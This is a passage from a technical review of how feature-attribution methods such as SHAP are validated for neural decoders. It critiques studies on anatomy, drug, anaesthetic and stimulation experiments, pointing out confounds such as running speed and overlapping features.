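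The zebrafish decoder predicted tail movement poorly. A correlation of 0.10 means that its predictions account for about 1% of the variation. Even if an attribution described this decoder faithfully, we could learn very little from it about how a fish moves its tail.

### Agreement with known anatomy and physiology

Ajioka and colleagues consider it reasonable that activity in the limb areas of somatosensory cortex should indicate whether a mouse is running, because mice feel the treadmill with their feet. The SHAP values peaked for activity about 0.1 seconds after the moment the decoder was classifying, so the decoder may have been using the sensation of running. That sensation is evidence that the mouse is running, but the mouse may not need it to run.

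The same study has better evidence, which doesn't depend on anatomy. A second decoder took whole images of the cortex as input. The researchers set one square of the image at a time to its average brightness and reran this decoder without retraining it. Masking the limb areas on the left lowered the AUROC most, by 0.054. This directly tests what the second decoder relied on, but the study applied SHAP to a different decoder.

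Ajioka and colleagues also trained new decoders on parts of the cortex. The AUROC was 0.966 with only the four limb regions with the highest SHAP values, and 0.938 with only the other 46 regions. A decoder could therefore be accurate without using those limb regions, so knowing the anatomy was not enough to tell whether a particular decoder used them.

Rouse and colleagues expected late activity to matter most because, in earlier studies, information about an item's value appeared in the orbitofrontal cortex about 200 milliseconds after a monkey saw the item. The SHAP values were highest late in the trial, but activity at about 100 milliseconds, when the recordings carried information only about the first item, also received credit. The researchers concluded that the decoder used this information too. They may well be right, since they could read the first item's value from the decoder's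 internal activity. But if activity is correlated from one moment to the next, a method that wrongly spread credit from late to earlier activity could have produced similar SHAP values.

Rouse and colleagues had a more direct test, but used it on other decoders. When they shuffled all activity after the monkey saw the second item, the performance of two conventionally trained decoders fell to near chance. Running the same test on the decoder that SHAP explained would have shown whether it relied on late activity too. They also cite evidence that disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex impairs decisions, but that evidence concerns the whole region, so it can't show whether SHAP divided the credit correctly among 50-millisecond steps.

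In the zebrafish, most of the highest-scoring neurons were in the pretectum, which earlier work had linked to visually guided tail movements. For one rightward movement that the decoder predicted well, the highest-scoring neurons were mostly on the right side. Morra and colleagues write that these observations appear to validate the right pretectum's role in rightward movements.

Morra and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by the gradient, so very active neurons tend to score highly even if the decoder has learned little. The fish were watching moving patterns, which activate the pretectum, so a network with random weights might have produced a similar map, and comparing the two would have been easy. Morra and colleagues do caution that their maps don't imply causality, and they leave photostimulation, which activates chosen neurons with light, to later work.

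### Stability and shuffled labels

Zou and colleagues calculated Shapley values for each driving session over three years. Motor cortex received 64% of the credit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and the same 32 of the 192 channels always ranked highest. This stability rules out the kind of sampling noise that affected the averaged SHAP scores in the GPT-2 experiment.

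A stable attribution can still be consistently wrong. For example, a ranking of electrodes by signal quality might be stable even though it ignores the decoder. Instability doesn't prove an attribution wrong either, because retraining can produce a decoder that relies on different channels.

A better reason to trust these Shapley values is that Zou and colleagues computed them for a linear decoder, where they follow directly from the weights under the interventional rule. But the researchers had trained this decoder separately, on features averaged within each channel, so the values describe a simplified version of the decoder that steered the car.

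Ajioka and colleagues compared their SHAP values with those of decoders trained on shuffled labels, which performed at chance. Many regions had higher values in the real decoders, and the limb areas stood out most. This suggests that the real decoders had learned something, but it is weak evidence that SHAP divided the credit correctly. A decoder trained on shuffled labels probably gives nearly the same output every time, so its predictions hardly differ from the average and SHAP has little credit to divide. Even a method that gave every region an equal share would produce larger values for the real decoder. Comparing each region's share of the credit would be more informative.

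### Agreement between methods

Researchers also run several attribution methods and trust the results that the methods share, a heuristic that *EEG-Xplain* (2026) describes as common. *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, which measured brain activity with light, treats agreement between integrated gradients and GradientSHAP as a reason for more confidence in the channels they identify. These two methods use similar calculations, and in the GPT-2 experiment, similar methods agreed with one another much more than with the effects of interventions.

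Two comparisons on scalp EEG from people with depression produced different results for DeepSHAP. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) applied five methods to decoders trained on recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. The gradient-based and perturbation-based methods largely agreed, but DeepSHAP distributed credit differently.

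In *E-MDD*, by contrast, DeepSHAP's ranking correlated at 0.948 with the ranking from occlusion (which blanks out parts of the input) and at 0.950 with that from integrated gradients. The researchers gave this consistency as one reason for choosing DeepSHAP. But occlusion and integrated gradients agreed even more closely with each other, at 0.985, so on consistency alone either would have been a better choice. The rankings covered 512 internal features of a pretrained network, whereas Šarčević and Frid scored the recorded channels. Agreement between methods may therefore depend on the decoder and on what the methods score, and neither comparison shows which method is right.

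A high overall correlation can also hide disagreement about an important input. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on sleep recordings. The two methods' channel rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but the methods agreed least about when the pulse channel mattered, which DeepLIFT ranked as the second most important channel.

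*EEG-Xplain* also compared attributions with the behaviour of several large pretrained EEG models. The researchers ranked patches of each recording by attribution and by how much the model's confidence dropped. For SHAP, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 1.00, depending on the model.

In one model, LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP and GradientSHAP all reached 0.80. In another, SHAP matched the drops in confidence perfectly, while the rankings from LIME and occlusion tended to be in the reverse order, so the majority of those three methods was wrong by this measure.

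These results come from only five patches per model, and a random ordering of five patches would reach 0.80 or better about 7% of the time. Occlusion's poor performance is also odd, since it too measures the effect of removing part of the input. The two procedures may have removed different amounts or filled the gaps differently.

*Feature Attribution-Based Explanation Comparison of Magnetoencephalography Decoding Models* (2025) compares decoders instead of attribution methods. Magnetoencephalography measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The paper reports that the similarity between different decoders' explanations was correlated with how well the decoders performed. If good decoders tend to receive similar explanations, they may be using the same information. But explanations that all come from one attribution method can also share that method's errors.

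### Why a match with the textbook is weak evidence

Suppose we are unsure whether a method is faithful, and it produces the map we expected. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{map})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{map})}=\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}\times\frac{P(\text{map}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{map}\mid\text{unfaithful})}.$$

The map should raise our confidence in the explanation method only if an unfaithful method would have been less likely to produce it. In the zebrafish study, a method that only highlighted active neurons would probably have highlighted the pretectum too, so the map is weak evidence that the method used is faithful.

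The design of an experiment can also make the expected map likely. Yamashiro, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced tactile coding in rat neocortex under darkness*, recorded LFPs from 32 electrodes in the forelimb and hindlimb areas of rat somatosensory cortex. They trained a network to tell rough flooring from smooth, and light from darkness. Occlusion showed that the forelimb electrodes contributed more to the predictions than the hindlimb electrodes. The researchers acknowledge that they expected this, because they had aligned every stretch of recording to the moment a forelimb touched the floor.

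A map can also look plausible when the experiment is flawed. In the main experiment, the rats walked for ten minutes in the light and then ten minutes in the dark, so the network could have distinguished light from dark using any slow drift in the recordings. If the drift was strongest at the forelimb electrodes, the map would look just as plausible.

The choice of method can be circular as well. If researchers choose a method because its maps look clear, they can't then use that clarity as evidence that the method works. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used LRP to explain some large EEG models and gradient × input for others, partly because gradient × input gave clearer maps where LRP failed. Both methods had done well in the earlier tests on simulated EEG, although those tests used convolutional networks trained for each task.

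Surprising maps are just as hard to interpret. Sleep experts identify deep sleep largely by slow waves in the delta range of scalp EEG, yet SHAP gave delta power little weight in the sleep decoder. This might be correct, since the recordings came from the subthalamic nucleus rather than the scalp, and Carver and colleagues had selected the contacts with the strongest beta activity. Delta power may instead have been informative but redundant, so the decoder learned not to rely on it. Or SHAP may have divided the credit badly among correlated bands.

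Carver and colleagues followed up the ranking by training new decoders on high beta alone, low gamma alone, and the two together. All three did poorly compared with the decoder that used every band. They concluded that the full decoder uses information from all the bands. The result shows that the other bands carry useful information that high beta and low gamma lack, but it doesn't show how much the original decoder relied on each band.

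To check the low SHAP score for delta, they could have replaced the delta power in each held-out stretch of sleep with the value from another stretch, then rerun the original decoder. If accuracy hardly changed, the score would look right. A large drop would be a reason to doubt it. The test would have been just as necessary if SHAP had ranked delta first, but few people would have thought to ask for it then.

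### What plausibility checks can do

Plausibility checks catch gross failures. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, the attributions to electrodes near the eyes gave the researchers good reason to suspect that the networks were relying on eye movements. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* similarly used attribution maps to help assess whether decoders of imagined hand movements used physiologically meaningful features. A decoder that relies on eye movements should produce a visibly different map from one that relies on motor cortex activity, so the map is informative if the attribution method works. Researchers can test the method separately by altering the signals from the suspect electrodes and rerunning the decoder.

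The checks are also reasonable in exploratory work, where a map only has to suggest what to study next. Šarčević and Frid describe their analysis as exploratory and warn against treating the patterns as definitive signs of depression. In the editorial *Advances in explainable analysis methods for cognitive and computational neuroscience*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to test whether explanations are biologically plausible and stable. They also warn that plausible explanations can be unfaithful, and call for interventions to separate correlation from mechanism.

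A list of the 20 highest-scoring neurons could help Morra and colleagues choose which cells to photostimulate, even if many of them had no effect. If stimulating those neurons moved the tail, we would learn something about the fish. To learn whether the decoder had relied on them, the researchers would still need to change the neurons' recorded activity and run the decoder again.

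## Drug experiments

In a drug experiment, the experimenter injects an animal with a drug on some days and with the same liquid without the drug (the vehicle) on others, then trains a decoder to tell the two kinds of recording apart, using "drug" and "vehicle" as the labels. If the experimenter randomizes the order, any reliable difference between the recordings comes from the drug. The drug may have acted on the recorded tissue or changed the animal's behaviour, which then changed the recordings.

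### Dopamine drugs in mice

*Neural effects of dopaminergic compounds revealed by multi-site electrophysiology and interpretable machine-learning* (Kapanaiah, Rosenbrock and colleagues, 2024) used this design with ten mice. Each mouse had electrodes at five sites: the prefrontal cortex, the mediodorsal thalamus (a deep region that exchanges signals with the prefrontal cortex), two parts of the dorsal hippocampus, and the ventral hippocampus. About every third day, in randomised order, each mouse received a vehicle or one of four drugs that act on the dopamine system. The researchers recorded for 10 minutes in an unfamiliar cage, gave the injection, and recorded for another 50 minutes.

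The researchers cut the recordings into 20-second stretches and calculated up to 510 features for each, but most of their analysis used only 150. Thirty of these measured power at each of five sites in six frequency bands. The other 120 measured directed connectivity, meaning how much the past activity at one site helps to predict the activity at another, for the 20 directed pairs of sites, also in six bands. They divided every value by that feature's average before the injection.

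The decoders were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each decoder was trained on data from eight mice (six for amphetamine) and tested on two others, so it could not succeed by recognising individual animals. The table gives the accuracy with all 510 features.

| Injection | Main action | Effect on running | Accuracy against vehicle (chance 50%) |
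|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | Raises dopamine levels | More | Just under 90% |
| Clozapine, high dose | Antipsychotic that blocks several receptors, including the dopamine receptors D1 and D2 | Less | Just under 90% |
| Clozapine, low dose | Same | Less | About 65% |
| Raclopride | Blocks D2 | Less | About 65% |
| SCH23390 | Blocks D1 | Less | About 65% |
| A second vehicle | None | – | About 50% |

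These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers tried 5,000 combinations of settings, kept the five that did best on held-out mice, and then measured accuracy on new splits of the same mice. This is a mild form of the leak that Glaser and colleagues warn about. Any inflation is probably small, though, because decoders trained to tell one vehicle from the other performed at chance, as did decoders trained on the minutes before the injection.

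### One frequency band at a time

Kapanaiah and colleagues computed the SHAP values from different decoders, each trained on either power or connectivity in a single frequency band. They did so because a decoder with access to every band may use only a few. If high gamma alone separates amphetamine from saline almost perfectly, adding beta barely improves the trees' predictions. A faithful attribution then gives beta almost no credit, even though amphetamine changed it. A decoder trained only on beta has to use whatever information beta carries about the drug.

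This was a sensible choice because the researchers wanted to know what the drug had changed, which is a question about information. Almost every band carried some information about almost every drug. But the resulting map doesn't show what any one decoder relied on, since it combines scores from many decoders that each used only one band. The approach also only partly solves the problem of overlapping features. Within a band, 20 connections share five sites, so a decoder can still rely on one connection and give little weight to another that the drug changed just as much.

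For each drug, band and type of feature, the researchers trained 500 decoders, using 100 splits of the mice with each of the five best settings. They took the absolute SHAP values from each decoder, rescaled them so that the highest was 1, and multiplied them by the decoder's accuracy minus 0.5. They averaged the results over the 500 decoders and then over four successive 10-minute periods. The resulting scores no longer divide a total among the features, as Shapley values do.

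Suppose the decoders for two bands are both 90% accurate. In one band, a single connection gets all the credit, so it scores 0.4 and the other 19 score zero. In the other, all 20 connections share the credit equally, and each scores 0.4. The scores add up to 0.4 in the first band and 8 in the second, although the decoders are equally accurate. The scaling makes weak decoders count for less, as intended, but the scores no longer satisfy the efficiency axiom, so we can't read a score as a connection's share of the decoder's performance.

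### The validity checks

In one of several checks on their maps, Kapanaiah and colleagues compared the maps for two doses of clozapine, which had a correlation of 0.52 and shared 21 of their 30 highest-ranked features. Random rankings would share only six or seven, so the maps contain a reproducible pattern. However, both maps came from the same mice and compared clozapine with the same saline sessions, so anything unusual about those sessions would have affected both maps.

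The shared saline sessions may also have affected one of the paper's conclusions about the brain, that clozapine's effects in these regions come more from blocking D1 than from blocking D2. The researchers infer this because clozapine's map resembled that of SCH23390, with correlations above 0.28, but not that of raclopride. However, they compared both clozapine and SCH23390 with saline, and raclopride with its own vehicle. The shared comparison could account for some of the resemblance, but not all of it, because the maps for amphetamine and low-dose clozapine had a correlation of only 0.065 despite sharing saline.

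As another check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a second boosted-tree algorithm. The SHAP maps from the two algorithms had correlations above 0.92 for every drug. The researchers used only connectivity features and gave the decoders all the bands at once, so the comparison doesn't directly test the single-band maps. The high agreement suggests the two algorithms learned similar things, but both sets of maps came from SHAP and could share its errors.

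The check closest to an independent answer compares the SHAP scores with how much each feature changed under the drug. The two were significantly correlated for every drug, which is good evidence that high-scoring features tend to carry information about the drug. It isn't evidence that the scores are faithful to the decoder, because ranking features by the size of their change would pass this check perfectly without using the decoder at all, much as edge filters did well on the planted images.

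Kapanaiah and colleagues also ran conventional *t*-tests on all 150 features. The pattern of *p*-values resembled the SHAP map, but few individual results remained significant after correction for 150 comparisons. The researchers conclude that their method is more sensitive, which seems premature because they set no comparable limit on false positives for SHAP. The extra features that SHAP highlights may reflect real effects or false positives.

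### Was the decoder detecting running?

Amphetamine made the mice run more, and the other drugs made them run less. Drugs of these types often have these effects. *Cortical high gamma network oscillations and connectivity* (2017) found that amphetamine and two other stimulating drugs mostly increased rats' movement, while antipsychotics reduced it. A decoder could therefore identify the drug by detecting how much the animal was moving.

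The mouse recordings contained plenty of information about movement. In 3,960 stretches of recording from the vehicle sessions, 90 of the 120 connectivity features and 26 of the 30 power features were significantly correlated with running speed. The correlations reached 0.78 for power and 0.42 for connectivity.

Kapanaiah and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that running does not explain their results:

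- Raclopride, SCH23390 and low-dose clozapine slowed the mice by similar amounts but produced different maps.
- Running is a confound only if it changes the brain signal. Experiments that used light to control the hippocampal theta rhythm had shown that the rhythm affects running speed. If a drug changes the rhythm and the rhythm changes the running, the change in the rhythm is a real effect of the drug.
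- The features most closely related to speed were mostly not the ones with the highest SHAP scores. The exceptions were some decoders that distinguished amphetamine from the drugs that block dopamine.

The first reason is fairly convincing for those three drugs, since a decoder that detected only running should have produced similar maps for all of them. It doesn't apply to amphetamine, the only drug that increased running. The second reason covers one rhythm, and the researchers don't have similar evidence for the other features that track speed.

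The third is weaker than it looks. If 26 power features carry information about running, a decoder needs only one of them to detect it. SHAP would then accurately give that feature most of the credit and the other 25 very little, and the correlation between SHAP scores and speed could be close to zero. The researchers trained on one band at a time because decoders can neglect overlapping features in this way.

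They also removed two mice from the amphetamine data because those mice had not started running more. That made sense if the drug had not worked in them, but it tied the drug label more closely to running. The two mice could have been a useful test of a decoder trained on the others. If it had still detected amphetamine in them, it could hardly have been relying on extra running. Failure would have been harder to interpret, because the drug might also have had little effect on their brains.

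The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a confound and say their method can't easily adjust for speed. But they could have trained a decoder on running speed alone to see how close it came to 90%. They could also have tested the original decoders on drug and vehicle stretches with matching speeds.

Other experiments have accounted for movement more directly. *Activity-State Dependent Reversal of Ketamine-Induced Resting State EEG Effects* (2022) used motion sensors on rats' heads to separate moving from resting periods, and found drug effects that were otherwise hidden. *5-MeO-DMT induces sleep-like LFP spectral signatures in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2024) found that a psychedelic reduced gamma power in rats even after adjusting for speed and theta power. These methods account only for the behaviour that was measured. Two mice moving at the same speed may still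 differ in alertness or sniffing.

Running confounds conclusions about the drug, but it doesn't necessarily make the SHAP values wrong. If a decoder detects amphetamine from a rhythm that reflects running, faithful SHAP values should attribute the decoder's output to that rhythm.

### How much of the answer was known?

Kapanaiah and colleagues knew which sessions involved a drug and which receptors each drug acts on, but they wanted to find out how the drugs would change directed connectivity between the five sites. A drug's effects can spread from the regions where it acts to connected regions, so we can't infer from raclopride blocking D2 whether delta connectivity from the thalamus to the hippocampus should score higher than theta connectivity in the opposite direction.

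Several earlier studies had found that antipsychotics reduce power in the cortex and hippocampus, especially in the gamma range, and the new results agreed. But those findings cover only some of the 30 power features, and they predict the direction of change, not how much credit each feature should get. The researchers also knew of no feature that the drug left unchanged, so they could not check whether SHAP assigned credit to features the drug did not affect.

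Comparing the drug and vehicle recordings can fill part of this gap by showing which features changed. But even a complete list of those features would not show which ones a decoder used. It would also omit any suppressors that the drug didn't affect, and if the decoder used them, attributing importance to them with SHAP would be correct.

### Before and after an injection

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Cost Modular Multi-Region Electrode for Distributed Network Recording*, recorded LFPs from eight brain regions in six rats. To model depression, they injected the rats with reserpine, which depletes dopamine and related transmitters. They compared recordings from before the injection with recordings from two hours after it. They trained a separate decoder for each rat, using power in five frequency bands at each site. In one representative rat, the decoder was right 96.4% of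 the time.

The drug may not have caused the difference, because the rats received no vehicle injection for comparison. The injection itself, or anything else that changed over the two hours, could also separate the recordings. *Short- and long-term modulation of rat prefrontal cortical activity* (2025) found that saline injections alone changed signals in the rat prefrontal cortex, probably because the procedure was stressful. That study could account for this effect because every rat received both the drug and saline, in random order.

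Wang and colleagues ranked the features with the decoder's built-in importance scores, not SHAP. In the representative rat, the top five were theta power at four sites and gamma power in the ventral hippocampus. Across all six rats, the only significant change was a fall in alpha power in the infralimbic cortex, a frontal region, and this feature was not in the top five. The mismatch is weak evidence that the attribution conflicts with the drug's known effect. With 40 comparisons and six rats, we'd expect about one significant result by chance, and a decoder for one rat can use changes that the other rats don't share.

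### Anaesthetics

Sometimes an animal's behaviour doesn't match the drug it was given, and then we can see which of the two a decoder detects. In *Cross-Anesthetic ECoG State Decoding Fails at the Decision Threshold, Not the Representation*, Zhang and Zhou (2026) trained decoders to tell awake from anaesthetised mice, using recordings from the surface of the cortex. They trained the decoders on four anaesthetics and tested them on a fifth. The main decoder was a logistic regression on power in eight frequency bands, averaged over all the electrodes.

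When Zhang and Zhou tested the decoder on ketamine, it classified every unconscious mouse as awake. After midazolam, it classified 80% of the sessions as anaesthetised even though the mice had woken up, apparently because traces of the drug's effect on the cortex remained. Zhang and Zhou conclude that the decoder was detecting the drugs' signatures and not consciousness. The ketamine result is based on only five unconscious sessions from three mice, but together the two errors are good evidence for this conclusion.

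The decoder's output still carried some information about ketamine. On a scale from 0 (awake) to 1 (anaesthetised), it averaged 0.107 for awake mice in the ketamine experiments and 0.215 for unconscious ones, both well below the threshold of 0.5. For mice unconscious under the other anaesthetics, the average was 0.762.

Zhang and Zhou did not compute SHAP values, but their figures show how much the choice of background data would matter. SHAP values add up to the decoder's output minus its average output on the background data. With the awake mice as the background, the values for the unconscious ketamine mice would sum to 0.108 on average, so the inputs as a whole would seem to push the decoder towards "anaesthetised". With the mice under other anaesthetics as the background, the values would sum to −0.547, and the inputs would seem to push it towards "awake". Both explanations would be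 correct. The first concerns how ketamine changes the output, and the second why the decoder treats ketamine differently from other anaesthetics.

Extending the decoder's frequency range to 200 Hz made it better at ranking unconscious ketamine sessions above awake ones, raising its AUROC from 0.767 to 0.867. High frequencies therefore contain useful information about ketamine. This result compares decoders with different inputs, so it doesn't measure how much the full decoder relied on high frequencies.

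*Quantitative electroencephalogram and machine learning to predict expired sevoflurane concentration in infants* (Kumar, Skowno and colleagues, 2025) shows the same difference between information and reliance, this time with SHAP and non-invasive recordings. The study used scalp EEG from 42 infants to predict which of four ranges their anaesthetic dose fell into. In two of the three best decoders, SHAP gave the most credit to the burst suppression ratio, the proportion of time in which the EEG is nearly flat. When the researchers retrained these two decoders without this feature, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 68.1% in one and from 67.5% to 67.2% in the other.

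Judging by the accuracy, the other features contained almost all the same information about the dose, though the original decoders could still have relied heavily on burst suppression, as SHAP indicated. The researchers also note that the remaining features' shares of the credit rose, but this isn't evidence of overlap, because shares always add up to 100%, so these had to rise either way.

Anaesthetists had set the doses during ordinary operations, so the doses were not randomised. A difference in the EEG between high and low doses might reflect the surgery or the infant's condition as well as the drug. The researchers also put one-minute stretches from the same infant into both the training and test sets, which may have raised the accuracy.

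Features can overlap because they are calculated from the same quantity. *Divergent periodic and aperiodic EEG signatures of Propofol versus sevoflurane anesthesia* (2026) used SHAP to explain a decoder that identified, again from scalp EEG, which of two anaesthetics a patient had received. The three highest-ranked features were relative theta power, the ratio of theta to alpha, and the ratio of theta to delta. All three depend on theta power, so we can learn little about the drugs from the order of these features.

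### Levodopa and walking

Levodopa relieves many symptoms of Parkinson's disease by replacing dopamine, and its effects rise and fall during the day. A stimulator that could detect these changes might adjust itself. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* (Scafa, de Seta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector, built using recordings from the subthalamic nucleus. In nine people whose stimulators were on, it was right 69.5% of the time without levodopa and 75.4% with it.

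Movement is a confound here too, because the patients walked better as the drug took effect. In half of the 18 hemispheres, low-beta power correlated significantly with walking speed over this period. Scafa and colleagues tuned the detector to ignore fast changes, such as those when a person starts or stops walking. This was reasonable, but it doesn't filter out changes linked to the gradual improvement in walking, which develops about as slowly as the drug's effect.

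In the same study, decoders classified whether a person was sitting, standing or walking. Without treatment, their F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, was 66.5%. When the researchers applied the same decoders to patients on levodopa and stimulation, the score fell to 38.2%. New decoders trained under treatment reached 63.4% in cross-validation and relied on different frequency bands.

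Attributions for a decoder trained on recordings made without levodopa may not apply well to a decoder trained on recordings made with it, even in the same person. Levodopa probably explains much of the difference in attributions, since it changed the signals that accompany walking. Training several decoders in each condition would show how much the attributions vary from retraining alone.

Medication can also confound a decoder of movement, since patients may move more when the medication is working. *Cortico-basal oscillations index naturalistic movements during deep brain stimulation* (2025) checked for this by repeating its analysis within 15-minute windows, in which the medication's effect was unlikely to change much, and found that the signals still predicted movement. A levodopa detector needs the opposite check, with movement held steady while the medication's effect changes.

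### Pain under morphine

Eken, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable fNIRS-based pain decoding under pharmacological conditions via deep transfer learning approach*, kept the drug separate from the label by training a decoder to identify painful shocks. Fourteen men received painful and non-painful electric shocks to the thumb before taking morphine or a placebo, and again 30, 60 and 90 minutes afterwards. The decoder used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen in the outer cortex. It was 97% accurate before the pill, and versions adapted to each later session were 90% to 92% accurate.

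An earlier analysis of the same recordings found that morphine weakened the response to pain in the medial frontopolar cortex, just behind the forehead. We might therefore expect decoders adapted to morphine to give this area less credit. This prediction is uncertain, because a smaller response can still be the most reliable one available.

The DeepSHAP results are inconclusive. Eken and colleagues found no consistent set of important regions across the seven decoders, but they averaged signed SHAP values over trials and took a positive average to mean that a region had helped the decoder. A positive SHAP value means that the region pushed the output towards "painful", which helps only when the shock was painful. A useful region should push towards "painful" on half the trials and away from it on the other half, so its average should be close to zero.

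The sign of such an average depends largely on chance, as it did for the averaged scores in the GPT-2 experiment. The important regions could therefore have seemed to change between sessions even if every decoder relied on the same ones. The paper's lists of regions also contradict each other. One includes the right premotor cortex among the positive contributors 30 minutes after morphine, but another leaves it out. Averaging absolute values, or averaging painful and non-painful trials separately, would have given a more meaningful comparison.

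### A possible test with ketamine

Recordings from inside the skull could provide more specific expectations. *Characterizing brain dynamics during ketamine-induced dissociation and subsequent interactions with propofol* (2023) recorded ten epilepsy patients with depth electrodes before and during a low dose of ketamine. According to a review, *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026), such recordings show more gamma activity in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, a rhythm of about 3 Hz in the posteromedial cortex, and weaker alpha in parts of the parietal and temporal lobes.

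Researchers could train a decoder to detect ketamine in new patients and test whether SHAP assigns importance to these signals. They would need a placebo session for each patient to separate the drug's effect from the passage of time. If SHAP assigned no importance to the 3 Hz rhythm, they could replace the rhythm with activity from the placebo session and rerun the decoder to find out whether SHAP was wrong or the decoder had not used the rhythm.

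## Electrical stimulation experiments

Experimenters can start and stop an electric current at chosen moments and alternate it with sham trials many times in one session, which they can't do with a drug. Stimulation should therefore test an attribution more precisely, provided we know how the current affected the recording.

### Identifying a stimulated nerve

If a researcher stimulates a nerve and trains a decoder to identify it from the response, the label is certain. Steele, Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Overlapping Lower-Limb Afferent Pathways from Human Epidural Spinal Recordings*, did this with recordings from the spinal cord rather than from inside the skull. Three people with complete spinal cord injuries each had a 32-contact paddle over the lower cord, where fibres from the leg nerves enter. Surgeons had implanted the paddles to deliver stimulation, but this experiment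 used them only to record. The researchers used electrodes on the skin to stimulate the common fibular nerve just below the knee and the tibial nerve at the ankle, in both legs.

Forty-two numbers described each response. Thirty-two were the amplitudes at the contacts, and the other ten covered the timing and complexity of the waveform, the shape of the voltage field and the background noise. The two nerves produced almost identical maps across the paddle, but a support vector machine with curved boundaries between the classes identified the correct nerve out of four 90.9% of the time.

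SHAP ranked contact 13 among the top three inputs for all four nerves. A high amplitude there pushed the decoder towards the fibular nerves, and a low one pushed it towards the tibial nerves. SHAP explains the decoder's output for each nerve separately. If the outputs are probabilities, they always sum to 1, so by the additivity axiom an input's four Shapley values must sum to zero. A contact that pushes the decoder towards some nerves must therefore push it away from others. We would expect this pattern from any contact that helped to separate fibular from tibial responses, so it doesn't suggest a special role for the tissue under contact 13.

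Knowing which nerve was active also doesn't tell us which contacts should get credit. The decoder may have told the nerves apart by the timing or spread of their signals, since signals from the ankle travel further than signals from the knee and so arrive later and probably more spread out. A slow drift between runs could also have helped the decoder, because the 200 pulses for each nerve came in a single run, at about two per second, and the researchers divided them at random between training and test sets.

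SHAP assigned little importance to the features describing the shape of the field, yet a decoder trained on those features alone was right 73.2% of the time. They carry plenty of information, but the full decoder could largely work without them because the other features come from the same contacts. The drop from 90.9% to 73.2% shows that the other features add information. It does not show that the full decoder relied on contact 13, although Steele and colleagues treat it as confirmation of the SHAP result.

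Their tests with weaker pulses provide better evidence. The researchers had trained the decoder on pulses at 120% of the current needed to move a muscle. At 80%, the same decoder recognised only 14% of left and 29% of right fibular responses, but 60% of left and 77% of right tibial responses. We would expect this from the SHAP values, because weaker pulses lower the amplitudes, and a low amplitude at contact 13 pushes the decoder towards "tibial".

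Steele and colleagues suggest that the two nerves' signals differ in how well they survive a weaker current. But new decoders trained at 80% did about equally well on all four nerves, so the imbalance probably came from the rule the first decoder had learned. Since amplitudes fell across the paddle, the result supports the general direction of the SHAP values but not contact 13's rank. Replacing that contact's amplitude with one from another trial and rerunning the decoder would test the rank, but the paper's main text doesn't report doing this.

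### Recovery from depression

When stimulation is a treatment, it can change a recording directly or by making the patient better. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023). Ten people whose depression had resisted other treatments received implants in the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the frontal lobes. After 24 weeks of stimulation, nine had responded and seven were in remission. The implants also recorded LFPs, which were usable in six patients.

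Five of the six patients improved in the typical way, so the researchers labelled those patients' first four weeks "sick" and their last four "stable response". They trained a neural network to tell the two periods apart using 20 features, including power in six frequency bands on each side of the brain. When they trained on four patients and tested on the fifth, the average AUROC was 0.87.

To explain the network they used a generative causal explainer instead of SHAP. It works in three steps:

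1. One network compresses the 20 features into a few numbers, and another reconstructs the features from them.
2. Training favours accurate reconstructions, and also favours solutions in which one chosen number strongly affects the classifier's output.
3. The researchers vary the chosen number and observe which reconstructed features change.

The largest changes were increases in alpha and beta power on the left, and in high beta and gamma power on the right.

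The generative method shows how the features change together as the classifier's answer changes, whereas SHAP divides the output into shares. Because the generative method learns which combinations of features occur, it can avoid many of the impossible recordings created by replacing features independently. But a feature that the classifier doesn't use will also change if it is correlated with one that the classifier uses.

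In the two-electrode example, where the decoder is $x_1-x_2$, an ideal version of the method would find the signal $s$ and vary it. Only electrode 1 would change, giving the pattern $(1,0)$, the same as Haufe's. The method would therefore miss the decoder's reliance on electrode 2, the suppressor. Its map is closer to showing which electrodes carry information about the signal than which ones the decoder relies on.

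Alagapan and colleagues separately tested whether the classifier relied on the chosen number. Randomising that number before reconstruction made the classifier perform worse, while randomising the others did not. They also shuffled clusters of related features and found that a similar set of features mattered to the classifier.

### Recovery or stimulation?

The researchers used the chosen number as their biomarker of depression and rescaled it to run from 0 (recovered) to 1 (sick). To exclude the immediate effects of the current, they used only recordings from a weekly pause of about seven and a half minutes in stimulation, and dropped the first ten seconds.

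The changes in beta power are evidence against a simple carry-over from stimulation, although an effect could easily outlast such a short break. Earlier studies had found that brief stimulation lowers beta power, so a carry-over of that short-term effect alone should have kept it low. But in all five patients, low-beta power on the left was below its pre-treatment level in the first four weeks and above it in the last four.

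This still doesn't separate recovery from the lasting effects of stimulation. As these five patients recovered, the months of stimulation and the time since surgery increased, and so, on average, did the voltage. In the week after a voltage increase, the biomarker fell by 0.18 on average, while symptom ratings showed no consistent change. The researchers see this as sensitivity to the treatment, but it could also mean that the biomarker partly measures the voltage.

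The best evidence that the biomarker tracks depression comes from the sixth patient, whose data the researchers had kept out of training. This patient started well and later relapsed. The biomarker moved from "response" to "sick", the reverse of the order in the training data, so it can't simply have been measuring time since surgery. It crossed the threshold about five weeks before the symptom ratings showed the relapse, and it agreed with the ratings 75% of the time over the 24 weeks. These results are encouraging, but they come from one patient.

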